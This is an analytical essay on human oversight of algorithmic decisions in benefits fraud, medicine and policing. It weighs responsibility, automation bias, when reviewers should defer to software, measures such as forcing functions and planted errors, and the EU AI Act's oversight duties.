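Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can make the people affected by a decision look responsible for the harm it causes them. They focus on explanations that software produces after a decision. One common kind, a counterfactual explanation, describes what would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan if you had offered more collateral".

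Lima and colleagues start from the idea that people are responsible for what they understand and control. A counterfactual explanation seems to give a rejected loan applicant both understanding and control, since she now knows what to change. Other people may therefore think she shares responsibility if the bank refuses her again. But she may have no more collateral to offer, and the explanation may describe the model's workings poorly. Designers also choose what an explanation reveals, so they could use it to draw attention away from their own decisions. Lima and colleagues add that software that gives reasons may itself seem blameworthy, which would also draw attention away from its designers.

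Lima and colleagues attribute to Wachter and others the reply that explanations help people understand a decision, challenge it, and get a different result in future. Robodebt supports the claim that explanations help people challenge decisions. Its notices explained nothing, so recipients could not tell how the department had calculated their debts and struggled to show that the debts were wrong. Officials still placed the burden on recipients, even though the software gave no explanation.

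Lima and colleagues draw on earlier research about blame, but they did not test whether explanations make people blame decision subjects. Their warning seems most persuasive when an explanation only advises people what to change. Such advice would not help the claimant whose brother pays half the rent, because he does not need to change anything. He needs to know that the agency counted the deposits as earnings, and he needs someone who will listen when he says they were not.

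### Does a human make the process seem fairer?

Yurrita and colleagues studied how people subject to such decisions see these arrangements. Their example was software that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes. Some thought a civil servant could correct the software's mistakes, or would give an owner the chance to argue. Almost all wanted the city to base its decision on relevant facts and tell owners which rule they had broken. One pointed out that having a small flat and a neighbour who complains does not prove that anyone is renting illegally.

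The researchers then had 223 people each read about one of eight versions of the process. In half of the versions, software flagged a property, and a civil servant assessed the result and decided whether to send a warning. In the others, the software's assessment led directly to a warning. The versions also varied in whether the software used rules or probabilities and whether it used public records or camera footage.

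Participants considered the process with a civil servant more capable, more honest and more benevolent (better disposed towards the people it affected) than the one without. On average, they considered neither process benevolent, rating it −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without on a scale from −3 to 3. They also rated the process with a civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Whether the software used rules or probabilities made no clear difference by itself, nor did the source of its data.

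Earlier studies had found little or no benefit from adding a human. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this was because the person in most of those studies only supervised the software, whereas the civil servant in their study made each decision. But participants knew about the civil servant's role only from a description, and none of them received a warning or tried to contest one. An agency whose staff approved every flag could publish the same description and look just as fair. People may therefore trust a process because they wrongly expect someone to use judgement in their case.

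*The Illusion of Opting* argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses a system and neglects whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper does not survey this research systematically, but its description fits most of the experiments in which a system gives wrong advice. Researchers counted how often pilots, doctors and hotline staff followed a mistaken output, but not whether a patient or a family could get the mistake corrected or how long it took.

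The paper also criticizes research on recourse, which looks for changes a person could make to get a better result from a system. Such research usually takes what the system measures as given. A claimant might learn how to lower his fraud score, for example by asking his brother to pay the landlord directly, and still have no way to ask why the agency treats shared rent as a sign of fraud.

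## When is it acceptable to defer to an algorithm?

Suppose the fraud software was right about a claimant. He had hidden his earnings, and any careful caseworker would have stopped his payment, but the one who stopped it never opened his file. He has lost nothing he was entitled to, so it isn't obvious that she did anything wrong. One argument that she did runs as follows:

1. People have a right to someone who can answer for a serious decision about them.
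2. Nobody can answer for a decision without having judged the reasons for it.
3. A person who lets a system's output replace her judgement has not judged those reasons.
4. She therefore wrongs the people affected, even when the output is correct.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody else at the agency has judged the reasons. People have a right to *someone* who can answer for the decision, so if her manager could explain it properly, the claimant would have what he is owed.

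### Do people have a right to an answer?

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) describes a view of responsibility that supports this right. On this view, being responsible means at most having to explain one's conduct to certain others, and blame depends on how good the explanation is. People owe each other these explanations as fellow moral agents, citizens or friends.

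In *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that there is some reason to welcome decisions for which nobody is responsible. They imagine a government that is about to offer aid to people of modest means. Either officials or an AI system could decide the applications, and both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. They assume that nobody would be responsible for the AI system's individual decisions.

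Many people would choose the officials. When something goes wrong, it helps to know whom to punish, who owes redress, who can explain the mistake and how to prevent another. Mainz and colleagues accept these reasons but add one against choosing the officials. When an official wrongly refuses an application, the applicant loses money, and the official becomes responsible for a wrong, which is bad for her too. She may face sanctions, blame and guilt.

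More controversially, they think that being responsible for a wrong makes her life go worse even if she never suffers any of these consequences. They support this with the case of a parent whose daughter and another woman have injured each other in a fight. One woman wrongfully attacked the other, who defended herself, and nobody will ever find out which of them was the attacker. The parent still has reason to hope that it was not her daughter.

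One objection is that automation also takes away the good of being responsible for right decisions. Mainz and colleagues reply that doing wrong may matter more than doing right, and that even if the two matter equally, automation is better when people usually decide wrongly. Suppose a right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10. If officials are right in four out of ten cases, each decision is worth −2 to them on average, whereas nobody gains or loses in this way from a machine's decision.

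Most offices do better than that. If a caseworker is right in nine cases out of ten, the average is +8. The argument for automation then works only if a wrong decision is more than nine times as bad for her as a right one is good.

Defenders of the right to an answer can also point out that officials benefit while applicants lose out. A public fund could make up for some of that loss without finding anyone at fault, but an explanation is harder to replace. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), people make sense of a harm partly by adjusting feelings such as resentment as they learn more about the motives and character of whoever caused it. An AI system can disrupt this process, so the people it harms may suffer a second harm because they cannot make sense of the first.

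Even if Mainz and colleagues are right, their argument doesn't support a caseworker who defers to a score, because she still makes the decision and their argument applies only when no human does.

### Tragic choices

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) makes a related argument about a narrower set of decisions. In a tragic choice, no decision can satisfy every moral obligation, so even a good decision leaves something to regret. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, has a duty to both and will fail one of them.

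People cope with tragic choices in several ways. Some persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, which is comfortable but false. Some accept responsibility and risk guilt and unfair blame. Others delegate the choice, which moves the burden to someone else. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to judge disturbing posts, and the moderators can be traumatised by the work. Danaher argues that a machine could make some tragic choices without suffering, but that we benefit only if we don't then look for a person to hold responsible.

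The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees, arguing that if a hospital's managers let a machine divide their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they could not have made it themselves without blame. Two farmers who disagree about how to share a field fairly may be wise to ask an arbitrator, and they are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line.

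Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and wants people to openly discuss whether to delegate a choice before doing so. Otherwise, an organisation could call an ordinary choice tragic to escape responsibility for it.

Whether a claimant hid his earnings is a question of fact, so the caseworker's decision is not tragic in this sense. The agency's choice of cut-off comes closer to being tragic, because a lower one catches more fraud but also stops more honest people's payments. Claimants have good reason to ask about the cut-off, though Danaher would sometimes prefer a system that hides how it weighs competing values. Sparing people blame does not require such secrecy. A doctor who draws lots between two patients can tell both families why she did so, and neither can fairly blame her for the result.

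Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, takes a middle position, arguing that someone should take responsibility for a gap only if certain conditions are met. Among other things, the threatened harm must be more than trivial, there must be reasons to call on a particular person to address it, and nothing else would achieve the same good. In the benefits office, a compensation fund might cover the claimant's losses so that no particular person has to, but someone would still be needed who can explain them.

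These arguments are more persuasive against blame and punishment than against a duty to explain. The right to an explanation is still in question mainly for people who think explanations matter only because they lead to better decisions.

### Can a person answer for trusting a system?

A doctor who relies on a blood test can tell the patient why she ordered it, how often it is wrong and how the result fits his symptoms, although she has not checked the chemistry. A post on a medical ethics blog run by the publisher BMJ argues that doctors who use AI must likewise be able to give good reasons for their decisions, but do not need to know an algorithm's inner workings.

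The second premise is therefore too strict. A person can also answer for a decision by giving good reasons for trusting the output in that case, as did the caseworker who knew how past claims with similar scores had turned out.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two ways a user can treat advice from a system that is more reliable than she is. She can let the output replace her own reasons ("preemptionism") or weigh it together with them (the "total evidence" view). The argument for replacement is that if the system is right more often than she is, any compromise between its answer and hers risks being less accurate than its answer alone. If this argument is correct, a rational person would choose substitution.

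Lange rejects full replacement, partly because a very reliable system can still lack information that its user has. A human expert may also hesitate when unsure, which warns the listener, but a system's output may carry no such sign. He proposes that users defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference when:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system
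- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

A letter explaining that a claimant's deposits are his brother's share of the rent would be a reason of the last kind. But the caseworker can find the letter only by opening the file, which is some of the work that deference was supposed to save. The doctor is better placed because she has usually spoken to the patient before the test result arrives.

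In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener also argues that people can be answerable for things that don't reflect their judgement. In his main example, a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver is answerable because he caused a harm that he had a duty to guard against. Many philosophers would excuse him, because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. On Kiener's view, the parents can demand that the driver acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care, and he would insult them if he shrugged the death off as bad luck.

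On this view, the caseworker owes the claimant an answer whether or not she judged his case, but she may not have a good one. The driver can truthfully say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control, but a caseworker who never opened the file cannot say she did her best unless her workload made it impossible to open it. Kiener's account therefore weakens the second premise as a claim about who owes an answer, but the complaint against the caseworker still stands.

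It also means that the caseworker may not be the only person who owes the claimant an explanation. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes because its software mistook a gap in the fog for a clear road and its owner had fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither fault would have caused the crash alone, but the software's designer and the owner are both answerable for it, and neither can use the other as an excuse. In the benefits office, the supplier and the manager could also owe the claimant an explanation. Kiener accepts that having so many answerable people creates practical difficulties.

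The third premise is much less controversial, because it nearly restates the definition of substitution. The difficult case is a caseworker who studied the software's record in January, found it excellent and has followed every score since. She has evaluated the system but hasn't judged any of the claims herself. Whether this is enough depends on how much better the system is than she is at judging claims, and on whether claimants have a right to reasons specific to them.

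### How good does the system have to be?

People tend to stop checking systems that are usually right, so Zerilli and colleagues propose that organisations should not use a decision tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. If staff will follow the tool anyway, it should at least be good enough that following it does little harm.

They give no figure for the standard, and they also describe it as near-perfect reliability, which is more demanding than being much better than people. A system that errs in 5% of cases is much better than people who err in 15%, but it is not nearly perfect.

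Zerilli and colleagues allow an exception for tools that are visibly unreliable. People stay alert when they use these tools, which may still help if they draw on more records than anyone could read, as some tools for predicting reoffending do. The person has to make the whole judgement herself and treat the output as one more piece of evidence. The researchers urge caution even here, because as the tool improves, its users may stop checking it without noticing.

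Another option is to divide the decision so that software handles only the parts it can do almost perfectly. New Zealand's accident compensation agency designed software that could accept simple claims but could not decline any. Staff would handle the rest. The software might mistakenly pay someone who was not entitled to compensation, but it could not refuse compensation to an injured person.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that the better-than-human condition is sometimes too strict. A less accurate system may be faster, or so much cheaper that the savings can pay for treating more patients elsewhere. They recognise that many people would object to missing cancers in order to treat ankle injuries slightly better.

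Their example of speed is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which each hour of delay raises the risk of death. One existing system predicts it a median of five hours before doctors would see the signs. Suppose doctors assess 100 patients and get 90 right, but miss five cases of sepsis. The system gets only 80 right and misses ten. If everyone with undetected sepsis dies, the doctors lose those five patients, plus another ten whom they diagnose correctly but too late. The system's early diagnoses all come in time, so only the ten patients it missed die, compared with 15 under the doctors.

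This works because a false alarm does little harm. Mainz and colleagues note that the treatment is mainly antibiotics and fluids, which are safe for most individual patients. But a false alarm about fraud can leave a family without rent money. Their argument therefore supports a benefits agency's use of fast software to approve claims, but not its use to stop payments.

### When does a reviewer help?

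Suppose the fraud software flags 2,000 claims and 5% of the flags are wrong. A caseworker who judged the same claims by herself would get 15% wrong, and her mistakes would be unrelated to the software's.

If she overrides the software whenever she disagrees, she corrects 85 of its 100 wrong flags. But she also overrides 15% of its 1,900 correct flags, which adds 285 mistakes. With the 15 wrong flags she misses, she makes 300 mistakes in total, the same number she would make without the software.

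| How she reviews flags | Wrong flags she corrects | Correct flags she overrides | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides whenever she disagrees | 85 | 285 | 300 |
| Overrides only when the file contains evidence the software did not use | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The figures in the last row are invented, but they show that a reviewer can improve on a system that is more accurate than she is. She has to correct more errors than she introduces. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *s* the share of its correct outputs that she spoils, review reduces mistakes only when

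*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

With an error rate of 5%, *c* has to be more than 19 times as large as *s*. A reviewer who overrides whenever she disagrees is only about six times as likely to override a wrong flag as a correct one, but under the selective rule she is 57 times as likely.

Human reviewers vary in how well they correct algorithms. Most of the judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while staff at a child welfare hotline often caught their software's errors.

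In a hospital, the same arithmetic could mean 200 more wrong diagnoses for every 2,000 patients if doctors overrode a system whenever they disagreed with it. It would be hard to tell those 200 patients that the hospital had respected them by letting doctors use their own judgement. The best reply to the claim that substitution wrongs people is that doctors may sometimes owe it to their patients to follow the system.

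Whether to defer depends on how much harm each mistake does, as well as how many mistakes there are. A reviewer who overrides the algorithm at every disagreement saves 85 honest people's payments but also pays 285 fraudsters. If stopping an honest person's payment does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as paying a fraudster, even this crude reviewer is better than none.

To judge when to defer to the software, the caseworker would need to know how often it errs, how often she errs and how many of her overrides were right. She can't find this out from her desk, but her managers could by re-checking a sample of claims. They should therefore answer for the choice of system, its error rate and the rule about when to override it. She should answer for what only she could have noticed, such as a letter in the file. If managers know that her overrides do more harm than good and keep her reviewing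 anyway, they are accepting extra mistakes so that they can say a person decides.

Medicine gives a further reason to place some of the accountability above the individual user. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises work by Price, who describes both local governance and central governance, in which federal agencies and medical organisations set rules and test systems. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. Without this information, a doctor could hardly tell whether a system suited her patient, but a regulator could have required its disclosure.

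### Does accuracy settle what each person is owed?

An agency that had measured everything could tell the claimant that its software is right 95% of the time and that its staff would do worse. This is a good defence of its policy, but the agency could give the same answer to all 2,000 people, including the 100 it has wrongly accused.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that when the risk of harm is high, decision-makers should not presume that a data-driven rule suits the person being judged. One reason is that adding a single record to the training data may change both the rule and who its exceptions are. Before applying a rule to someone, a decision-maker should consider how far it accounts for that person's circumstances, how uncertain its prediction is, and how much harm a mistake would do. The right to be an exception does not require the person to prove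 that the rule got their case wrong, and it does not forbid agencies to use such rules.

A defender of deference can reply that individual attention harms other people if it leads to more mistakes. The selective reviewer avoids this conflict because she looks at each file and still reduces the total number of mistakes. Individual attention and accuracy conflict only where people cannot improve on the system's output, as may be true of some medical scans.

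The most disputed question is whether substitution wrongs a person whose result was correct. If a court convicted a guilty man without hearing him, most people would say it had wronged him, even though he deserved the sentence. Few patients who recovered would complain that their doctor had followed a scanner's correct finding without questioning it. A doctor and patient want the same thing, and the patient can refuse treatment or ask for a second opinion. The court used its power against the man, and a hearing was his chance to resist it. Stopping a payment is more like the conviction, which is a reason to think that even the claimant who hid his earnings has a complaint.

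## Which measures keep people answerable, and how well do they work?

In some experiments, people showed less automation bias when they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions or think before seeing a system's advice, but neither measure works reliably. Agencies and lawmakers can do more to change a caseworker's situation through job design, planning and legal duties, but researchers have hardly tested those measures.

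### Telling people that they will have to explain

The best-known test is *Accountability and Automation Bias*, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid, and the researchers told some of them they would have to justify their performance, or one aspect of it, afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those who expected to answer for something else, such as response speed, did not get the same benefit.

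If this result carries over to benefits offices, an office that judges its caseworkers by claims per hour is holding them accountable for the wrong thing. *Computer Says No* also suggests, based on the experiment, that staff might examine advice more thoroughly if they had direct contact with the people it affects. An office could try this by having caseworkers ring claimants before stopping their payments.

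The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check instruments without one causing the other. Airline pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little.

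In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers had made them accountable. People have many reasons to check an aid that is wrong 40% of the time, so the result may not apply to software that is wrong 2% of the time. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, found little research on accountability in work with automation.

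Accountability can also make deference worse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that someone who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if she doubts that she can explain her objection. The earlier calculation of blame shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that either kind of mistake costs the caseworker 10 units of blame, and that writing a report costs her 4 units of effort. If *p* is the probability that the system is wrong, she overrides only when

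10 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*) + 4

so *p* must exceed 70%. If she also had to write a report when she followed the system, the 4 units would appear on both sides and cancel out, and the threshold would fall to 50%.

Many offices ask for reasons only when staff disagree with the software. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that still need evaluation. An office that wants its staff to judge claims should also ask for reasons when they agree with the software, at least in a random sample of cases. A caseworker with four minutes per file would probably paste in the same sentence each time, so the office would also have to give her time to write her actual reasons.

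### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can build cognitive forcing functions into software. These are features that interrupt a quick, habitual judgement so that the user has to think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

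In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The 2026 comparison describes the same trade-off and adds that too much disruption can overload users and make their work worse.

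Explanations help only in some cases, though they seem attractive because they don't slow anyone down. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A fraud score that links to the suspicious bank deposit meets this condition, but one that comes with a chart of 40 weighted factors probably does not.

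*AI Watchdog* describes a more serious setting in which forcing people to think also failed, a study where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in "need for cognition", meaning they got little enjoyment from hard thinking. If this holds generally, the designs work worst for the people who most need them.

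Even physicians who had answered first gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA, the medical search system, was wrong. Recording the first answer still helps keep people accountable. If the caseworker writes "pay" before she sees the score and "stop" afterwards, her manager can ask what changed her mind. The manager can also count such changes across the office to see how much the score influences staff, even if they never override it.

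If reading a file takes ten minutes and the office now allows four, making staff judge all 2,000 flagged claims first would take an extra 200 hours. An office that can't spare those hours could require a first judgement for one claim in ten, chosen at random.

Another design has people choose from several possible answers, so that they can't simply copy one. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers that includes the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on its own if the set contains only one answer; otherwise, a person must choose. In some tasks, people were more accurate when choosing from such a set than when they could give any answer. But if the set contains only a wrong answer, the system acts on it without anyone reviewing it.

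### Planting mistakes for people to find

To keep screeners alert when real threats are rare, airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this method in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

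A benefits office could add invented, wrongly flagged claims to a caseworker's queue. If two in every hundred real flags are wrong and the office adds eight invented claims per hundred real ones, about one file in 11 would have a wrong flag, instead of one in 50. The caseworker would then find errors more often when she reads the files.

Planted claims would also show managers what an override rate conceals. Recall the two offices that each overrode six of their 2,000 flags, one because its software was good and the other because its staff missed or ignored nearly all of the errors. Suppose both offices plant 100 wrong flags:

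| | Careful office with good software | Hurried office with poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of real flags | 6 | 6 |
| Planted wrong flags that staff override | 100 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Estimated wrong flags among real claims | 6 ÷ 1.00 = 6 | 6 ÷ 0.06 = 100 |

The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that staff never override a correct flag. It would also be rough, because it is based on only six catches. But a manager who saw the second column would find it hard to keep claiming that 99.7% of flags were right.

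The EDPS also recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people assess the same decision. They can work one after the other, or without seeing each other's conclusions, which keeps one person's bias from influencing the other. A second person adds little if both rely on the score. Two reviewers who each catch 6% of the score's errors would together catch about 12%, even if they caught different ones.

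### What a person needs before she can answer

A caseworker who wants to judge for herself may still lack the means. Sterz and colleagues hold that human oversight is effective when the person responsible for it meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | How the caseworker might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | Her supervisor reverses overrides by default |
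| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She sees the score but not the records behind it |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She is too exhausted to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected | Her bonus depends on how much money she recovers |

In their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and the right intentions. If an agency denies the caseworker the records or the time to read them, it also loses some of its grounds for blaming her. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, and the agency remains responsible for what it could have prevented.

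The conditions largely overlap with Wagner's criteria for identifying rubber-stamping, but they also consider the overseer's motives. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, such as when an HR manager has to invite the best candidates and also correct an unfair ranking. A caseworker who must clear a queue and also catch wrong flags has a similar conflict.

Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it depends on the setting. Their framework helps an agency find what is missing, but it doesn't give an inspector a standard to apply. The four conditions also don't guarantee accountability, since a caseworker could meet them all in an office where claimants can't reach her.

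Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) argue in *Design for Operator Contestability* that the people who oversee an AI system can be accountable for its decisions only if they have the necessary control, so designers must give them the means to contest its output. They propose building in "defeaters", a philosopher's term for information that undermines a conclusion. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence, such as a warning from the software that it has merged records with two different dates of birth. A rebutting defeater suggests that the conclusion is false, such as a letter explaining the claimant's deposits. Overseers also need the authority and mental capacity to act on what they find.

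The proposal assigns the duty to designers, who can carry it out, whereas a caseworker can't redesign her own screen. But designers can build warnings only for problems they have thought of, and the agency still decides how long the caseworker has to read them. The proposal is an argument about what designers owe, and a trial would be needed to show whether staff use defeaters (reasons to doubt the system's output) when they see them.

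### Settling who answers before the system arrives

How well these measures work depends largely on managers, who often introduce software without deciding who will answer for it. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner's *Computer Says No* calls the result a "responsibility vacuum", in which managers, developers, data staff and caseworkers all contribute to a decision but nobody can say which of them is responsible for it.

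With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed guidelines and a digital questionnaire called VERA for mapping responsibility. VERA first asks an organisation to name everyone involved with the system. It then asks:

- who decides whether to introduce the system, and who develops, implements, uses, secures and evaluates it
- who must solve the problem and bear the consequences if, for example, the system misses its targets or someone uses it incorrectly
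- who may stop the system, change how staff use it or correct its data
- which channels exist for communication and complaints.

VERA accepts "nobody" as an answer and flags tasks and responsibilities that nobody has. It also flags evaluators who would be checking their own work, people who are responsible for something they have no authority to change, and missing channels between groups. It is based on the principle that a person's responsibility can never exceed their scope for making decisions.

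Suppose the benefits agency answers that the caseworker bears the consequences of data errors, that only the supplier can correct the data, and that she has no way to contact the supplier. VERA would reveal her lack of authority and the missing channel before the software merged anyone's records. An organisation chart might never show either problem.

Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers could not test the guidelines and VERA in case studies as planned. They instead discussed both with academics and with representatives of workers and employers, so there is no evidence yet that organisations using VERA answer for their decisions any better. The tool also accepts answers without checking them against what happens in practice. A manager can truthfully enter that caseworkers may override the score, but still show disapproval when they do.

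The EDPS reports that clerks in the Polish job centres had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override a profile. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, which may partly explain why clerks changed so few profiles.

The EDPS therefore asks organisations to provide decent working conditions, give staff enough time for review, and protect those who override a system. It recommends training people on examples of the system's failures, which reduced automation bias in some studies. It also wants outside auditors to check both how a system performs and how people use it. One such audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but this figure is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

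The EDPS says that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume the decisions are automated and design oversight accordingly. This would prevent an agency from treating a caseworker's signature as proof that someone had judged the claim. But the guidance expressly offers no legal interpretation, so the presumption is advice rather than a legal requirement.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

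The legal duties are in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it operates
- remain aware of automation bias
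- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Accountable AI*, Constantino reads the two articles together as binding both developers and deployers, because a control feature is useless if nobody with authority uses it.

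Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but the trials with physicians trained in AI showed that awareness of this one is a weak remedy. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out one bias when exhaustion and poor motivation can also ruin oversight. The list also omits workload. A claimant's lawyer could argue that four minutes per file is not the "support" that Article 26 requires, but a court might not agree.

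An essay in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that regulators who demand oversight that people cannot reliably perform set those people up to break the law. This is a real danger if courts judge oversight by whether a person caught a particular error. The danger would be smaller if courts asked whether the provider and deployer had given that person a fair chance to catch it, which is closer to the text of the two articles.

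In December 2026, neither article applies yet. The delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 has become law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator, give the main dates:

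| Applies from | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits |
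| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The benefits agency already has one relevant duty under the AI Act, which is to take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The agency must also comply with the GDPR. But until December 2027, the AI Act does not require it to give the caseworker authority over the score.

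According to Legal 500, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. The new dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only provided more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Sterz and colleagues object that Article 14 is too vague to show when oversight is effective. Postponing the requirements does not resolve either complaint.

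### Do oversight rules give false security?

Green objects to the whole approach of relying on human oversight of government algorithms. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that people must have discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely.

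He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of their oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions overrode their risk assessment tools, but often to detain people the tools had recommended releasing.

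Green thinks that officials who trust an algorithm only if staff override it often should improve it or stop using it. He finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case, where the court defended the use of a risk score by saying it had made no difference to the sentence. There is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change sentences, but if it does change them, courts need a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

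Oversight policies also let vendors and agency leaders shirk accountability. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but the chief had chosen to give them that system. Austria's employment service took credit for its algorithm's precision, then answered critics by saying the algorithm was only a "second opinion".

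Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm. It would rule out uses that violate fundamental rights, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. In other cases people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

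The agency would also have to show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Researchers would test this first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and could reject the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments may use the technology only after the council has publicly discussed and approved their reports.

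The agency would need evidence that caseworkers who see the fraud software's score make better decisions than those who don't. As the earlier arithmetic on overrides showed, good software alone does not ensure better decisions. Green found no policy that required such a test before an agency adopted a system.

Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to dismiss human oversight because nobody has settled what makes it effective. They point to cases where people caught errors, including at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Green also mentions the Allegheny study, and accepts that better design could improve oversight, though by an unknown amount. But he thinks that even perfect oversight would leave some systems unjust and make them harder to oppose.

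Green's proposal also solves only part of the claimant's problem. Public approval gives him someone who must answer for the choice of software, which he lacks when the agency blames its caseworker, but not someone who can explain why his own payment stopped. Green does not want to remove people from decisions, so the agency could provide both, as long as it showed that its caseworkers had the means to judge.

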